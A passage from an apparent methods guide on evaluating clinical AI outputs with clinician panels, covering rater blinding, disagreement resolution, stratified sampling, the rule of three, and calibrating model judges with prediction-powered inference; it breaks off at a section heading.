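Suppose reviewers add 0.5 points to any text they believe an expert wrote. If they guess authorship at chance, the bias is zero, because they add those points to model-written text as often as to human-written text. If they guess correctly 90% of the time, human-written text gains 0.4 points over model-written text. A team should therefore ask reviewers to guess who wrote each text after they have finished scoring.

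Removing obvious clues may not be enough to hide an answer's source, because length and style can still reveal it. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, deleted phrases such as "I am an artificial intelligence" from ChatGPT 3.5's answers to questions about drugs. To test the blinding, they also checked how often the three evaluators correctly identified ChatGPT's answers. The evaluators scored physicians' answers much higher but also found more factual errors in ChatGPT's, so prejudice against ChatGPT is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

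Editing the outputs to look alike makes blinding more secure. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues gave all the blinded answers a similar layout, length and style in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026). But reviewers then score text that no user would see. If a model's answers are too long to read on a ward round, shortening them removes a fault that reviewers should find.

### Averages, votes and third opinions

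When reviewers disagree, a team can average their scores, take a majority vote, have them discuss the output or ask another reviewer. Averaging adds no cost and suits graded scales, but an average of "safe" and "dangerous" isn't a useful verdict.

Bentley and colleagues used the majority vote of three clinicians, who were unanimous on 336 of 450 verdicts and split two to one on 113. All three differed on the remaining verdict, so the researchers used the psychologist's rating. A majority vote can hide serious disagreements. The most common disagreement between pairs of clinicians, accounting for 63 of 229, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

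Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) compared several rules for reaching a panel's conclusion in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, using images instead of text. Two separate panels of three radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays, and the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the panels' conclusions matched under each rule. The radiologists held their discussions through anonymous online comments so that nobody could defer to a senior colleague.

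| Finding | One radiologist from each panel | Majority vote | Present if any radiologist saw it | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Hazy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

When radiologists disagreed about a fracture, it was usually because some had missed it. Once one radiologist pointed it out, the others usually accepted it, so a majority vote would have rejected correct findings. For fluid in the lungs, they disagreed about how much counted as abnormal, and discussion helped more than either voting rule. Two rounds of discussion settled 88% of disagreements but required extra readings from all three radiologists.

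If one reviewer finds that a summary omits an allergy and two don't, the team should check the record instead of counting votes. Averaging the ratings or discussing them is more appropriate when reviewers disagree about whether a summary is too long.

A third reviewer doesn't have to see every disagreement. Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested six models on 30 patient cases in Polish and English, which produced 360 responses. Two physicians scored each response out of 24, using an answer key that listed plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the tests needed to confirm it. Their scores differed on 125 responses, mostly by one or two points. The team sent the 18 responses with the widest gaps, three to eight points, to a more experienced physician and averaged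 the two scores for the rest.

If a third reading takes ten minutes, 18 of them take three hours and 125 take 21 hours. The extra 18 hours would probably have changed little. Even third scores for the 18 responses with the widest gaps between the first two scores could together have moved the average over all responses by at most 0.2 points, assuming each fell between the first two. The study found differences of 2.8 to 6.7 points between English and Polish.

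The third physician's score replaced the average of the other two. This makes sense if the third physician is clearly more accurate, but otherwise averaging all three scores would be more precise. The third reviewer also needs the same information as the others. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, two gum disease specialists settled five disagreements by discussion and sent seven to a third. For data-protection reasons, the third specialist saw only case summaries rather than the full charts and X-rays.

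### Measuring agreement before discussion

Teams should calculate agreement from reviewers' independent scores. Suppose two reviewers each pass half of 100 summaries and agree on 80, which gives a kappa of 0.60. If they then discuss the other 20 until they agree, kappa rises to 1, but only because they settled every disagreement. A hospital that wants to know how far it can trust one doctor's verdict needs the kappa from before the discussion.

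The original scores also matter for the standard error. If three reviewers talk until they all give a summary a 4, they have produced one joint judgment, and entering it as three independent ratings will make the result look more precise than it is.

Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues calculated agreement before the third physician saw anything, and the ICC for a single reviewer was 0.972. The answer key probably explains much of this agreement, because it left the physicians little to decide. The models also varied widely in quality, with average scores from below 10 to above 19, which raised the ICC.

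### When a narrow rubric misses what matters

Reviewers using the same answer key could agree closely while their scores missed a problem, because the key gave full marks for tests that were sufficient to confirm a diagnosis and took nothing off for unnecessary ones. GPT-5 had the highest scores but suggested about 19 tests per case. Whenever one of its plausible diagnoses earned full marks for tests, it had proposed more than the minimum. Two physicians could apply the key perfectly and never record that a patient would undergo a dozen unnecessary tests. The researchers noticed the problem only because they analysed the cost of the tests separately.

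Narrow criteria are biased towards what is easy to write down. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), a companion to the study of 823 cases, reports that clinicians found some kinds of clinical reasoning hard to turn into criteria. One reviewer thought the rubrics were too generic for some situations.

A specific question, such as "Could anything here harm this patient, and what?", lets reviewers record a problem that the rubric doesn't cover. A general question about satisfaction isn't enough, because the physicians in Ben Shitrit and colleagues' study were no more satisfied with answers whose citations were accurate and relevant than with other answers. Reviewers will probably agree less on the harm question than on the checklist items, so the team should report agreement on it separately and read the comments. If several reviewers raise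 the same fault, the team can add it to the rubric and have them check the earlier outputs for it.

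## Choosing which outputs to review

The calculations so far assume that the outputs a panel reads are typical of the ones clinicians will use. A summarising tool might write 50,000 summaries a year, and a panel might read 200 of them. How the team picks those 200 has some effect on the precision of the overall result, and a much larger effect on what the team can learn about rare or dangerous cases.

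### Convenience, random and stratified samples

A convenience sample consists of the outputs that are easiest to get. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), physicians trying out software that drafts notes from recorded consultations checked 10 of their own drafts on two different days. The researchers kept the number low to limit the burden, and it covered most of a physician's notes on those days. Checking most of a day's notes makes it harder to select only the better drafts, but if physicians save the extra work for quiet days, the sample will underrepresent notes from busy ones.

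McKinney and colleagues suggest taking consecutive cases, so that the study includes unclear presentations as well as textbook ones. Researchers then no longer pick individual cases, but they still pick the dates, and consecutive cases from one January may include many of influenza.

In a simple random sample, every output has the same chance of selection, so the result applies to the whole pool within a margin of error that the team can calculate. However, the sample will include few rare cases. If emergencies make up 5% of use, a random sample of 200 outputs contains ten on average, and about one such sample in 16 contains five or fewer.

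In a stratified sample, the team fixes these numbers in advance by dividing the outputs into groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each. It must define the strata by something known before the review, such as specialty, triage category or record length. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, summaries of longer notes scored lower for thoroughness, with a correlation of −0.31. Length would therefore be a reasonable basis for strata, although it explains only about a tenth of the variation in those scores. That study stratified by specialty instead, taking 35% of its patients from family or internal medicine and the rest from two groups of other specialties.

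Some teams stratify their samples for coverage rather than precision. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026) drew 200 notes from 33 specialties at a Californian medical center to catalogue the kinds of changes clinicians make. The sample included at least two notes from each specialty that had two or more. Two notes can reveal a kind of error, but they are too few to show how often it occurs. Every sampled note contained a section that a clinician had edited, so the sample can't show how many drafts needed no editing.

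### Dividing 200 reviews among three strata

Suppose 80% of a tool's summaries are for routine cases, 15% for complex cases and 5% for emergencies. They fail review 2%, 10% and 30% of the time. To estimate the overall failure rate, the team weights each stratum's rate by its share of real use:

Overall rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + W₃p₃

W is a stratum's share of use and p is its failure rate in the sample. Here the overall rate is 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.30, or 4.6%. The variance of the estimate is:

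Variance = W₁²S₁² ÷ n₁ + W₂²S₂² ÷ n₂ + W₃²S₃² ÷ n₃

S is the standard deviation of scores within a stratum and n is the number of reviews it receives. For pass/fail verdicts, S is √(p(1 − p)), which gives 0.14 for routine cases, 0.30 for complex ones and 0.46 for emergencies. (If the team reads a large part of a stratum, that stratum's term shrinks in proportion to the part left unread.)

For a given budget, the variance is smallest when each stratum's number of reviews is proportional to:

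W × S ÷ √c

Here c is the cost of one review in that stratum. The rule is standard in survey statistics, and SAS's software manual *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure* gives it in this form. When costs are equal, it is called Neyman allocation. Large strata get more reviews because they count for more in the overall average, and varied strata get more because a few reviews estimate their averages less precisely.

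W × S is 0.112 for routine cases, 0.045 for complex ones and 0.023 for emergencies. If every review costs the same, 200 reviews divide in those proportions into about 125 routine cases, 50 complex ones and 25 emergencies.

| Plan | Routine | Complex | Emergency | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, emergency rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 160 | about 30 | about 10 | 1.5 points | about 14 points |
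| Strata in proportion to use | 160 | 30 | 10 | 1.4 points | 14 points |
| Strata by the rule | 125 | 50 | 25 | 1.3 points | 9 points |
| Equal numbers | 67 | 67 | 66 | 1.5 points | 6 points |

A simple random sample would need about 270 reviews to estimate the overall rate as precisely as the rule does, so stratifying saves some 13 hours of reading at the PDSQI-9 junior physicians' pace. For the same number of reviews, though, the rule improves precision only slightly. The overall rate is 4.6%, give or take 2.5 points with the rule and 2.9 points without it.

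The main gain is a more precise estimate for the emergency stratum. With 25 reviews and eight or so failures, the team could estimate that the tool fails in roughly 12% to 48% of emergencies. With ten reviews, the range would be about 2% to 58%, which includes the failure rate for routine cases. Dividing the reviews equally among the strata would improve the emergency estimate further, because that stratum would get more than six times as many reviews as in a simple random sample, with about the same precision overall.

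The rule minimises only the error of the overall average, so it can assign too few reviews to a stratum whose records take longer to read. Suppose an emergency record takes four times as long to read as the others. For the same total time, the rule now gives about 152 routine reviews, 61 complex ones and 15 or 16 emergencies. This lowers the overall standard error by only 0.05 points and leaves the team with about ten fewer emergency reviews. A team that cares about a particular stratum should first set a minimum number of reviews for it, then apply the rule to the remaining time.

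These standard errors leave out differences in strictness between reviewers. For a panel of three reviewers whose failure rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, including those differences gives a standard error of 1.7 points with the rule and 1.9 points with a simple random sample.

### When the team guesses wrong

To use the rule, a team has to guess the failure rates that the study is meant to measure. A bad guess doesn't bias the result, because the weights correct for the number of reviews in each stratum, but it can make the result much less precise. A hospital that assumed routine summaries were safe and gave them only 20 of its 200 reviews would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, twice the 1.3 it could have had.

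*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested one way to choose outputs for review, using non-medical data that people had already labelled in full. The labels recorded whether the cited evidence supported each answer from 19 question-answering systems. The researchers sorted each system's answers into ten strata by an automatic score, used the scores to predict which strata would vary most, and used more labels from those strata. Compared with allocating labels in proportion to stratum size, this reduced the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems. The change in squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

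In the worst case, the method cut one system's top stratum from 25 labels to five because its automatic scores were nearly perfect, even though people had found 23% of the answers in that stratum unsupported. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation, which doesn't require guesses about variation.

Equal allocation can make estimates less accurate when some strata are tiny. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a general-knowledge exam by the model's stated confidence, then simulated checking 200 of them. The typical error in estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points with equal allocation, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with the ideal allocation. The usual formula gives about 2.8 for a simple random sample, so equal allocation was worse than not stratifying. Most answers fell into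 a few confidence levels, but equal allocation took most of its sample from the others. Knowing the ideal allocation in advance would have improved on proportional allocation by only 0.05 points.

Cautious unequal allocation can still save some work. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) needed 22.9% fewer labels on average than a simple random sample for the same precision. They allocated labels by a smaller model's uncertainty, but added a large constant to every stratum's share so no stratum could get more than about 1.7 times as many labels per output as another. Their tests used non-medical benchmarks with answer keys, where nobody disputes a verdict. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates savings of up to 12.9% when a model's scores predict human ratings well in one stratum and poorly in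 another.

For a clinical team, sampling outputs in proportion to the size of each stratum, with a minimum of 25 or 30 from each clinically important one, seems a sensible default. This would give most of the available precision without relying on a guess about which outputs are safe.

### What no harmful outputs in 50 can rule out

A tool may still produce harmful summaries even if a panel reads 50 and finds none harmful. If a share p of all outputs is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, a rate is implausible if this chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest plausible rate, p ≈ 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

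Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, to guard against concluding that a drug is safe because nobody saw a side effect. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* used it to plan a study of 1,250 patients given an inhaled painkiller. If none of them had liver trouble, the true rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000.

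| Outputs read, none harmful | Highest plausible rate of harm | Reading time for one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 9 hours |
| 130 | 2.3% | 24 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 55 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 182 hours |

(The times again assume the PDSQI-9 junior physicians' pace. The second row is Tam and colleagues' recommended number for decision support.)

At 50,000 summaries a year, a rate of 6% would mean 3,000 harmful ones. Even a study that found no harmful summaries among 300 would not rule out 500 a year.

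Having more reviewers read the same outputs does not lower these limits. Three doctors who each read the same 50 summaries produce 150 ratings, but the sample is still 50 summaries, so the limit is 6%, not 2%. Extra reviewers do make it more likely that someone notices a harmful summary in the sample. If one doctor catches 80% of harmful summaries, a clean result from that doctor leaves a rate of up to 7.5% plausible. With three such doctors who miss things independently, the limit falls to just over 6%, and adding more doctors can't bring it below 6%.

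The rule also works within a subgroup, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for age and sex. In the 200-review example, if 25 emergency summaries were all clean, the harm rate in emergencies could still plausibly be as high as about 11%. This figure comes from the exact formula, which is slightly better than the shortcut for samples this small.

A stratified sample can give a higher upper limit on the overall rate of harm than a simple random sample of the same size. If reviewers find no harm in a simple random sample of 200 outputs, the limit is 1.5%. With the 125, 50 and 25 split, all the harm could be in routine cases, where finding none in 125 outputs gives a limit of 2.4%. Routine cases are 80% of use, so the limit for all outputs is 1.9%.

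However, stratifying helps a lot when the team has good reason to expect harm in one type of case. Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful, and all the harmful outputs are among the emergency summaries, 2% of which are harmful. To have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful output, the team would need to read about 3,000 outputs chosen at random from the whole set, but only about 150 chosen at random from the emergency summaries.

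### Adding hard cases and weighting them back

Enrichment means including more hard cases than occur in practice. The rule's plan for 200 reviews is already mildly enriched, because emergencies make up 12.5% of the sample but only 5% of use. The team would expect 15 failures in the 200 reviews, a raw rate of 7.5%, when the true rate is 4.6%. The raw rate therefore overstates the tool's failure rate, and the weighted formula corrects it.

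Enriching a sample with hard cases can separate models that look similar on easy ones. *Medmarks* (2026) describes HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 conversations chosen from HealthBench's 5,000 because leading models did badly on them. In OpenAI's published scores for its 2025 models, GPT-5 with extended reasoning led the older o3 by 67.2 to 59.8 on the full set and by 46.2 to 31.6 on the hard set, so the gap roughly doubled, from 7.4 points to 14.6. If scores vary about as much between conversations in both sets, a study needs only about a quarter as many conversations to detect a gap twice as large.

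The drawback of oversampling hard cases is that the mix of cases can determine which model scores higher. HealthBench Professional, for example, deliberately includes many hard cases. If hard cases make up 10% of a hospital's use, a test that includes them at 3.5 times that rate has 35% hard cases.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on ordinary cases | 3% | 6% |
| Failure rate on hard cases | 50% | 30% |
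| Overall failure rate in real use | 7.7% | 8.4% |
| Raw failure rate in the enriched test | 19.5% | 14.4% |

Model A fails slightly less often in real use, but Model B does clearly better on the enriched test. A hospital might prefer Model B if failures on hard cases do more damage, but it should base that choice on the two separate failure rates rather than a total that depends on the test's mix of cases.

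Results therefore need reweighting to state or compare overall rates in real use, but not to report each stratum separately. Reweighting is sometimes impossible because nobody knows how common each kind of case is. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (2026) tested models on 54 emergency cases that the researchers had selected from one centre's records, with equal numbers of easier, middling and harder ones. Rare diseases featured in 22 of them. Such a set can show what kinds of mistakes models make, but its average score isn't an estimate of how they would do on an ordinary shift.

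Choosing cases because current models fail on them also puts those models at a disadvantage in comparisons with new ones. Some of the failures will have happened by chance, so a new model of the same quality would get some of those cases right.

Adding bad outputs to the sample, such as the deliberately flawed summaries in the PDSQI-9 study, also raises reliability. If ordinary summaries had half the variance in quality and reviewers disagreed as much as before, the form's reliability for one reviewer would fall from about 0.57 to about 0.40. A hospital using the form on a good model's summaries should expect reliability closer to 0.40.

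### Looking for disagreements and errors

Reviewers agree about most HealthBench outputs, and the ones they dispute are hard to predict. A team would therefore gain little by trying to reserve second and third opinions for likely disputes. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from features such as reply length and reached an AUC of only 0.58. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen disputed case gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen undisputed one, so guessing would score 0.5. Predictions from numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.485.

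An AUC of 0.58 is of very little practical use. If the predicted risks follow bell curves, 100 extra opinions on the fifth of HealthBench cases with the highest predicted risk would reach about 30 disputed cases, compared with 22 or 23 if the cases were chosen at random. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of eye scans for diabetic damage that predicted disagreement with an AUC of 0.78, which would raise the 30 to about 53. Disagreement may have been easier to predict in that study because grading scans is more standardised than judging free text.

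Adaptive sampling, which uses each round of reviews to choose what to review next, has done better at finding errors. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (November 2026) had a model decide which changes in a patient's drugs marked the start of a new line of treatment. Clinicians then checked seven patients per round and replaced the model's decisions with their own. The study counted how many of the 136 patients clinicians had to check before the remaining error fell to 5%.

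| How the next patients were chosen | Patients checked |
|---|---|
| Adaptive method | 63 |
| The model's own confidence | 84 |
| At random | 112 |

The adaptive method needed 44% fewer reviews than random selection. But the aim was to correct a dataset, and the 63 patients would be a poor sample for estimating the model's error rate, because the method picked patients whose data were likely to contain errors.

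Targeted review can also miss most errors. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked passages translated from Pali, an ancient Indian language, by their risk of error. A panel of language models judged that 140 of the 500 riskiest passages (28.0%) had a major error. Weighting each stratum by its size gave an estimate of 2.9% for the whole collection, or about 1,363 passages, so about nine in ten major errors were outside the riskiest 500.

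The same gap can arise when clinicians read only what an automatic check has flagged. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a model answered 1,664 questions about patients' records, and an automated grader marked 78 answers as wrong. An oncologist reviewed those 78, along with 38 pairs of answers in which rewording the question had changed whether the answer was right. This was a sensible way to find out how serious the known errors were, but the oncologist did not read most of the 1,586 answers that the grader had marked as right. If the oncologist had also read a random 100 of those and found no errors, up to 3% of the 1,586, or about 48 answers, could still plausibly have been wrong. Finding no errors in a random 300 would have lowered that to about 16.

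## Using model judges to extend a small clinician panel

A model judge is a language model that scores another model's outputs, usually on the same rubric clinicians use. It can score thousands of outputs for less than a clinician's daily pay, but its scores are useful only if they help predict what clinicians would say. Clinicians still need to score some of the outputs so that the team can check and correct the judge.

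### Setting up and testing a judge

Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, built a judge for the PDSQI-9, the form for scoring summaries of patients' notes. Its prompt contained what the physicians had seen: the notes, the summary, the specialty of the doctor who would read it, and the rubric. Some versions also included up to five scored examples, which is called few-shot prompting (zero-shot prompting includes none). *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare, reports that examples made some judges, including GPT-4o, worse.

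The researchers used 160 of the 200 summaries to develop the judge and kept 40 for testing. They ran the judge seven times on each summary and compared its median scores with the physicians' medians. The best of the eight models they tried, GPT-o3-mini, had an ICC of 0.818. One run took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents, while a physician needed about 600 seconds, which costs $18 at $110 an hour. The ICC is based on seven runs, which would cost about 35 cents.

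The ICC of 0.818 overstates the agreement between the judge and the physicians because it measures the reliability of their scores averaged together. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the agreement between the two is 0.818 ÷ (2 − 0.818), or about 0.69. Both figures are "consistency" ICCs, so they don't reflect the judge's leniency. Its scores were typically equal to the physicians' or one point higher.

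The published interval, 0.772 to 0.854, is about what the standard formula gives if the scores on the eight five-point criteria for each of the 40 summaries count as independent. If each summary counted only once, the interval would be about 0.66 to 0.90.

On a second task, 31 lists of patients' current problems drawn from another hospital's records, the ICC was 0.710. Newer models have replaced GPT-o3-mini and may well make better judges, but a team that changes the model, the prompt or the rubric must retest the judge. Retesting is cheap if the team has kept its clinicians' ratings, because the new judge can score the same outputs for a few dollars.

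### A three-model jury in South Africa

Some teams average the scores of several model judges and call the group a jury. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) tested a jury of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Panels of two specialists reviewed 300 South African hospital cases and agreed on their own diagnoses. They then scored 300 diagnoses from language models and 30 from ward doctors, using five-point scales for four qualities, including safety. The jury scored 3,334 diagnoses on the same scales.

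For the comparison with the panels, the jury received the specialists' diagnoses and reasoning as the correct answer. Specialists therefore still had to diagnose the cases, but the researchers could compare ten models without asking specialists to score ten diagnoses for every patient.

The jury's scores were about one point lower than the panels'. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), the companion paper that compares the ten models, corrected this with isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with the panel score that usually went with it but never gives a higher raw score a lower corrected one. If diagnoses that a judge scored 3 averaged 4 from the panels, a 3 becomes a 4. The correction removed the average gap, but individual safety scores still typically differed from the panels' by 1.33 points, compared with 1.7 before.

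After correction, the jury ranked eight of the models in nearly the same order as the panels did (Kendall's tau of 0.82). But the panels had not scored any diagnoses from four of the ten models in the final comparison, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The corrected scores for those four assume that the jury was as strict with them as with the mostly older models the panels had scored.

### Did the human panels make more dangerous errors?

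A second set of specialist panels re-scored 30 of the diagnoses, using the same information as the jury. Rouillard and colleagues report a severe error rate of 16.7% for these panels and 4.2% for the jury. An error was severe if the first panel had given a diagnosis a safety score of 1 or 2 and the second panel or the jury scored it at least three points higher.

These rates cover only diagnoses that the first panel considered unsafe. The jury made four severe errors, so its 4.2% rate implies 95 unsafe diagnoses. The second panels saw only two of the nine diagnoses on which any evaluator made a severe error, so their 16.7% rate must be either one severe error in six unsafe diagnoses or two in 12. Two in 12 fits the paper's other statistics better.

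| | Severe errors | Unsafe diagnoses scored | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury | 4 | 95 | 4.2% | 1% to 10% |
| Second panels | 2 | 12 | 16.7% | 2% to 48% |

With one fewer error, the second panels' error rate would have been 8.3%. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p = 0.13 for the difference between the jury's rate and the panels'. Rouillard and colleagues instead calculate a 96.3% probability that the jury's true rate is lower. They start by assuming that every error rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Because there are only 12 diagnoses, this assumption raises the panels' estimated rate from 17% to 21%.

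The jury's raw safety scores averaged 0.9 points below the panels', and this strictness also helped it on this measure, because a judge that gave every diagnosis the lowest safety score would never make a severe error of this kind. A fairer comparison would also count the safe diagnoses that each evaluator marked as dangerous.

The first panel was not always right either. In one of the nine cases, it marked a diagnosis down for omitting tuberculosis, even though the diagnosis included it. In another, the specialists considered the patient's age, but the jury did not have that information.

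The jury did not appear worse than a second panel at noticing danger in these data, but there are too few data to show that it was better. Using three judges also added little protection, since in five of the eight cases where at least one jury model made a severe error, at least two of the three made it.

### Where judges and clinicians disagree

Model judges did much worse in Rwanda. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared five judges with six clinicians on about 3,000 answers to questions from community health workers. They considered a judge equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its average score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, met this standard on four of 11 criteria. GPT-5 was too harsh on eight criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight.

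A weighted jury was equivalent on five criteria, but the researchers had chosen its weights using the same scores. A simple average of the five judges' scores was equivalent on only one. None of the judges detected demographic bias in the answers, though some clinicians did. The most expensive judge cost about $0.12 per answer, compared with $9.17 for the clinicians.

A judge that is always half a point too harsh would fail this test, but a team could easily correct its scores. Poor agreement about which answers are better is more serious. Kendall's tau averaged 0.24 between judges and clinicians, 0.37 between clinicians and 0.51 between judges. The judges agreed with one another more than with the clinicians, so their consensus is weak evidence that clinicians would agree.

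Results were probably better in South Africa partly because specialists had already supplied the right diagnosis. The German study by Philipp and colleagues also provided reference answers, for exam-style questions, and its best judge agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as individual physicians did (kappa 0.694 versus 0.709). The model judges in the Rwandan study were given a general rubric and four scored examples, but no reference answers. Williams and colleagues suggest that the type of rubric matters too, since OpenAI reported much better agreement on HealthBench, where the judge makes yes/no decisions on specific criteria.

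Judges can also be too lenient about safety, though how lenient they seem depends partly on which clinician they are compared with. In Afrasyab's study of replies to health questions with missing information, four judges approved between 66% and 84% of the 50 replies, while clinician O approved 52% and clinician G approved 70%. All four judges were significantly more lenient than O, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than G.

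Some judges favour answers from their own model. In the German study, four of five judges marked their own model's answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than unrelated judges did. In Afrasyab's study, GPT-5.5 judging alone rated 14% of its own replies overconfident, while the other three judges rated 30% overconfident. Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues also found, in *Who Judges the Judge?*, that judges' verdicts on French medical answers depended on which model had written them. Rouillard and colleagues found no such favouritism, perhaps because the reference diagnoses left less room for it.

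### What a validation on 40 cases can show

In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested model judges on 40 eConsults, which are written questions from one physician to a specialist. GPT-4.1 drafted a reply to each, and three physicians decided whether the draft agreed with the specialist's reply. The model judges did the same task, with one example of agreement and one of disagreement in the prompt. The best judge, DeepSeek R1, had a kappa of 0.75 with the physicians' majority verdict (95% interval 0.47 to 0.90).

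The physicians passed 20 drafts and failed 20, so chance agreement was 50%, and a kappa of 0.75 means the judge matched them on 35 of the 40. The interval corresponds to agreement on anywhere from 74% to 95% of cases. If the hospital used this judge on 10,000 more drafts, it would still know the judge's accuracy only within that range. Narrowing the range requires more physician verdicts, and halving it would take about 160 cases in total.

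The published accuracy figures also imply that all five of the judge's mistakes were drafts it passed and the physicians had failed. It caught 15 of the 20 discordant drafts, or 75%, with an interval from about 51% to 91%. For a hospital trying to detect bad advice, this figure matters more than kappa.

Wu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.75 between the judge and the physician majority, compared with 0.69 to 0.90 between individual physicians and the majority. Each physician's own vote counts towards that majority, which raises the physicians' figures. Kappa was 0.34 to 0.59 between pairs of physicians and 0.55 to 0.65 between the judge and each physician. On this fairer comparison, the judge looks at least as good as a fourth physician, but 40 cases are too few to establish that, and choosing the best of several judges on the same cases biases its scores upwards.

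### Correcting the judge's average

A team can correct a biased judge's average as it would correct the average of lenient junior reviewers, by using outputs that clinicians have also scored. Suppose the 40 eConsults were a random sample of a hospital's drafts, and the judge passed 65% of 10,000 others. On the 40, the judge passed 25 and the physicians passed 20, so the judge's pass rate was 12.5 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 65% gives a corrected pass rate of 52.5%.

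This is the idea behind *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions:

Estimate = judge's mean on all outputs + mean of (clinician's score − judge's score) on a random subset

The judge's bias raises or lowers the first term and has the opposite effect on the second, so it cancels out on average. The remaining error is due to chance and comes mostly from the estimated gap. In the eConsult example, the gap has a standard error of 5.2 points, whereas an estimate from the physicians' 40 verdicts alone would have a standard error of 7.9 points.

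A team can usually do better by giving the judge's scores a weight, w, instead of counting them in full. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimator in this form:

Estimate = w × judge's mean on the other outputs + mean of (clinician's score − w × judge's score) on the subset

The result is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance. If the judge has scored so many outputs that the first term is almost exact, and clinicians have scored n, the variance is:

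Variance = (σ_C² − 2wρσ_Cσ_J + w²σ_J²) ÷ n

Here σ_C and σ_J are the standard deviations of the clinicians' and the judge's scores, and ρ is the correlation between them. The variance is smallest when w = ρσ_C ÷ σ_J. Substituting that weight gives:

Smallest variance = σ_C² × (1 − ρ²) ÷ n

An estimate from clinician ratings alone would have a variance of σ_C² ÷ n, so the judge multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.7, this factor is 0.51, and 100 clinician ratings combined with the judge give about the same precision as 100 ÷ 0.51, or 196, clinician ratings alone. Without the weight, and if both sets of scores vary equally, the factor would be 2 × (1 − ρ), so the judge would make the estimate less precise if the correlation were below 0.5.

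The published results allow rough estimates of what real judges would add:

| Judge and task | Approximate correlation with clinicians | What 100 clinician ratings would be worth |
|---|---|---|
| eConsult judge, agreement with the specialist | 0.77 | 250 |
| PDSQI-9 judge, whole form | 0.69 | 192 |
| South African jury, diagnosis | 0.68 | 185 |
| South African jury, safety | 0.52 | 138 |
| Rwandan judges, average over pairs | 0.37 | 116 |

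(The South African figures are rank correlations. The others are calculated from published agreement figures, and the Rwandan one assumes bell-shaped scores.)

The gain is much smaller for safety than for diagnosis. It would be almost zero for demographic bias in Rwanda, where the judges gave nearly every answer a perfect score.

These gains depend on the judge scoring far more outputs than the clinicians do. With a correlation of 0.7, 100 clinician ratings are worth 179 if the judge scores another 900 outputs, but only 132 if it scores another 100.

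The correlation is an estimate. If a team measures a correlation of 0.7 on 40 outputs, the 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.83, so 100 expert ratings could give the precision of anywhere from 133 to about 320. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for how many expert ratings a study needs for a given number of predictions. A cautious team would use a correlation near the bottom of its interval in these formulas.

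Teams normally have to estimate the best weight from the data too. *PPI++* (2023) does this automatically and is essentially never worse than using expert ratings alone, but that result applies to large samples. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a weak judge can make the estimate worse in a small sample. For bell-shaped data, the judge helps only if its correlation with the clinician ratings exceeds 1 ÷ √(n − 2), which is about 0.16 with 40 clinician ratings and 0.35 with ten. Most of the judges in the table would easily exceed these thresholds, so a small panel risks little by trying the method, provided it avoids three mistakes.

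### What makes the correction fail

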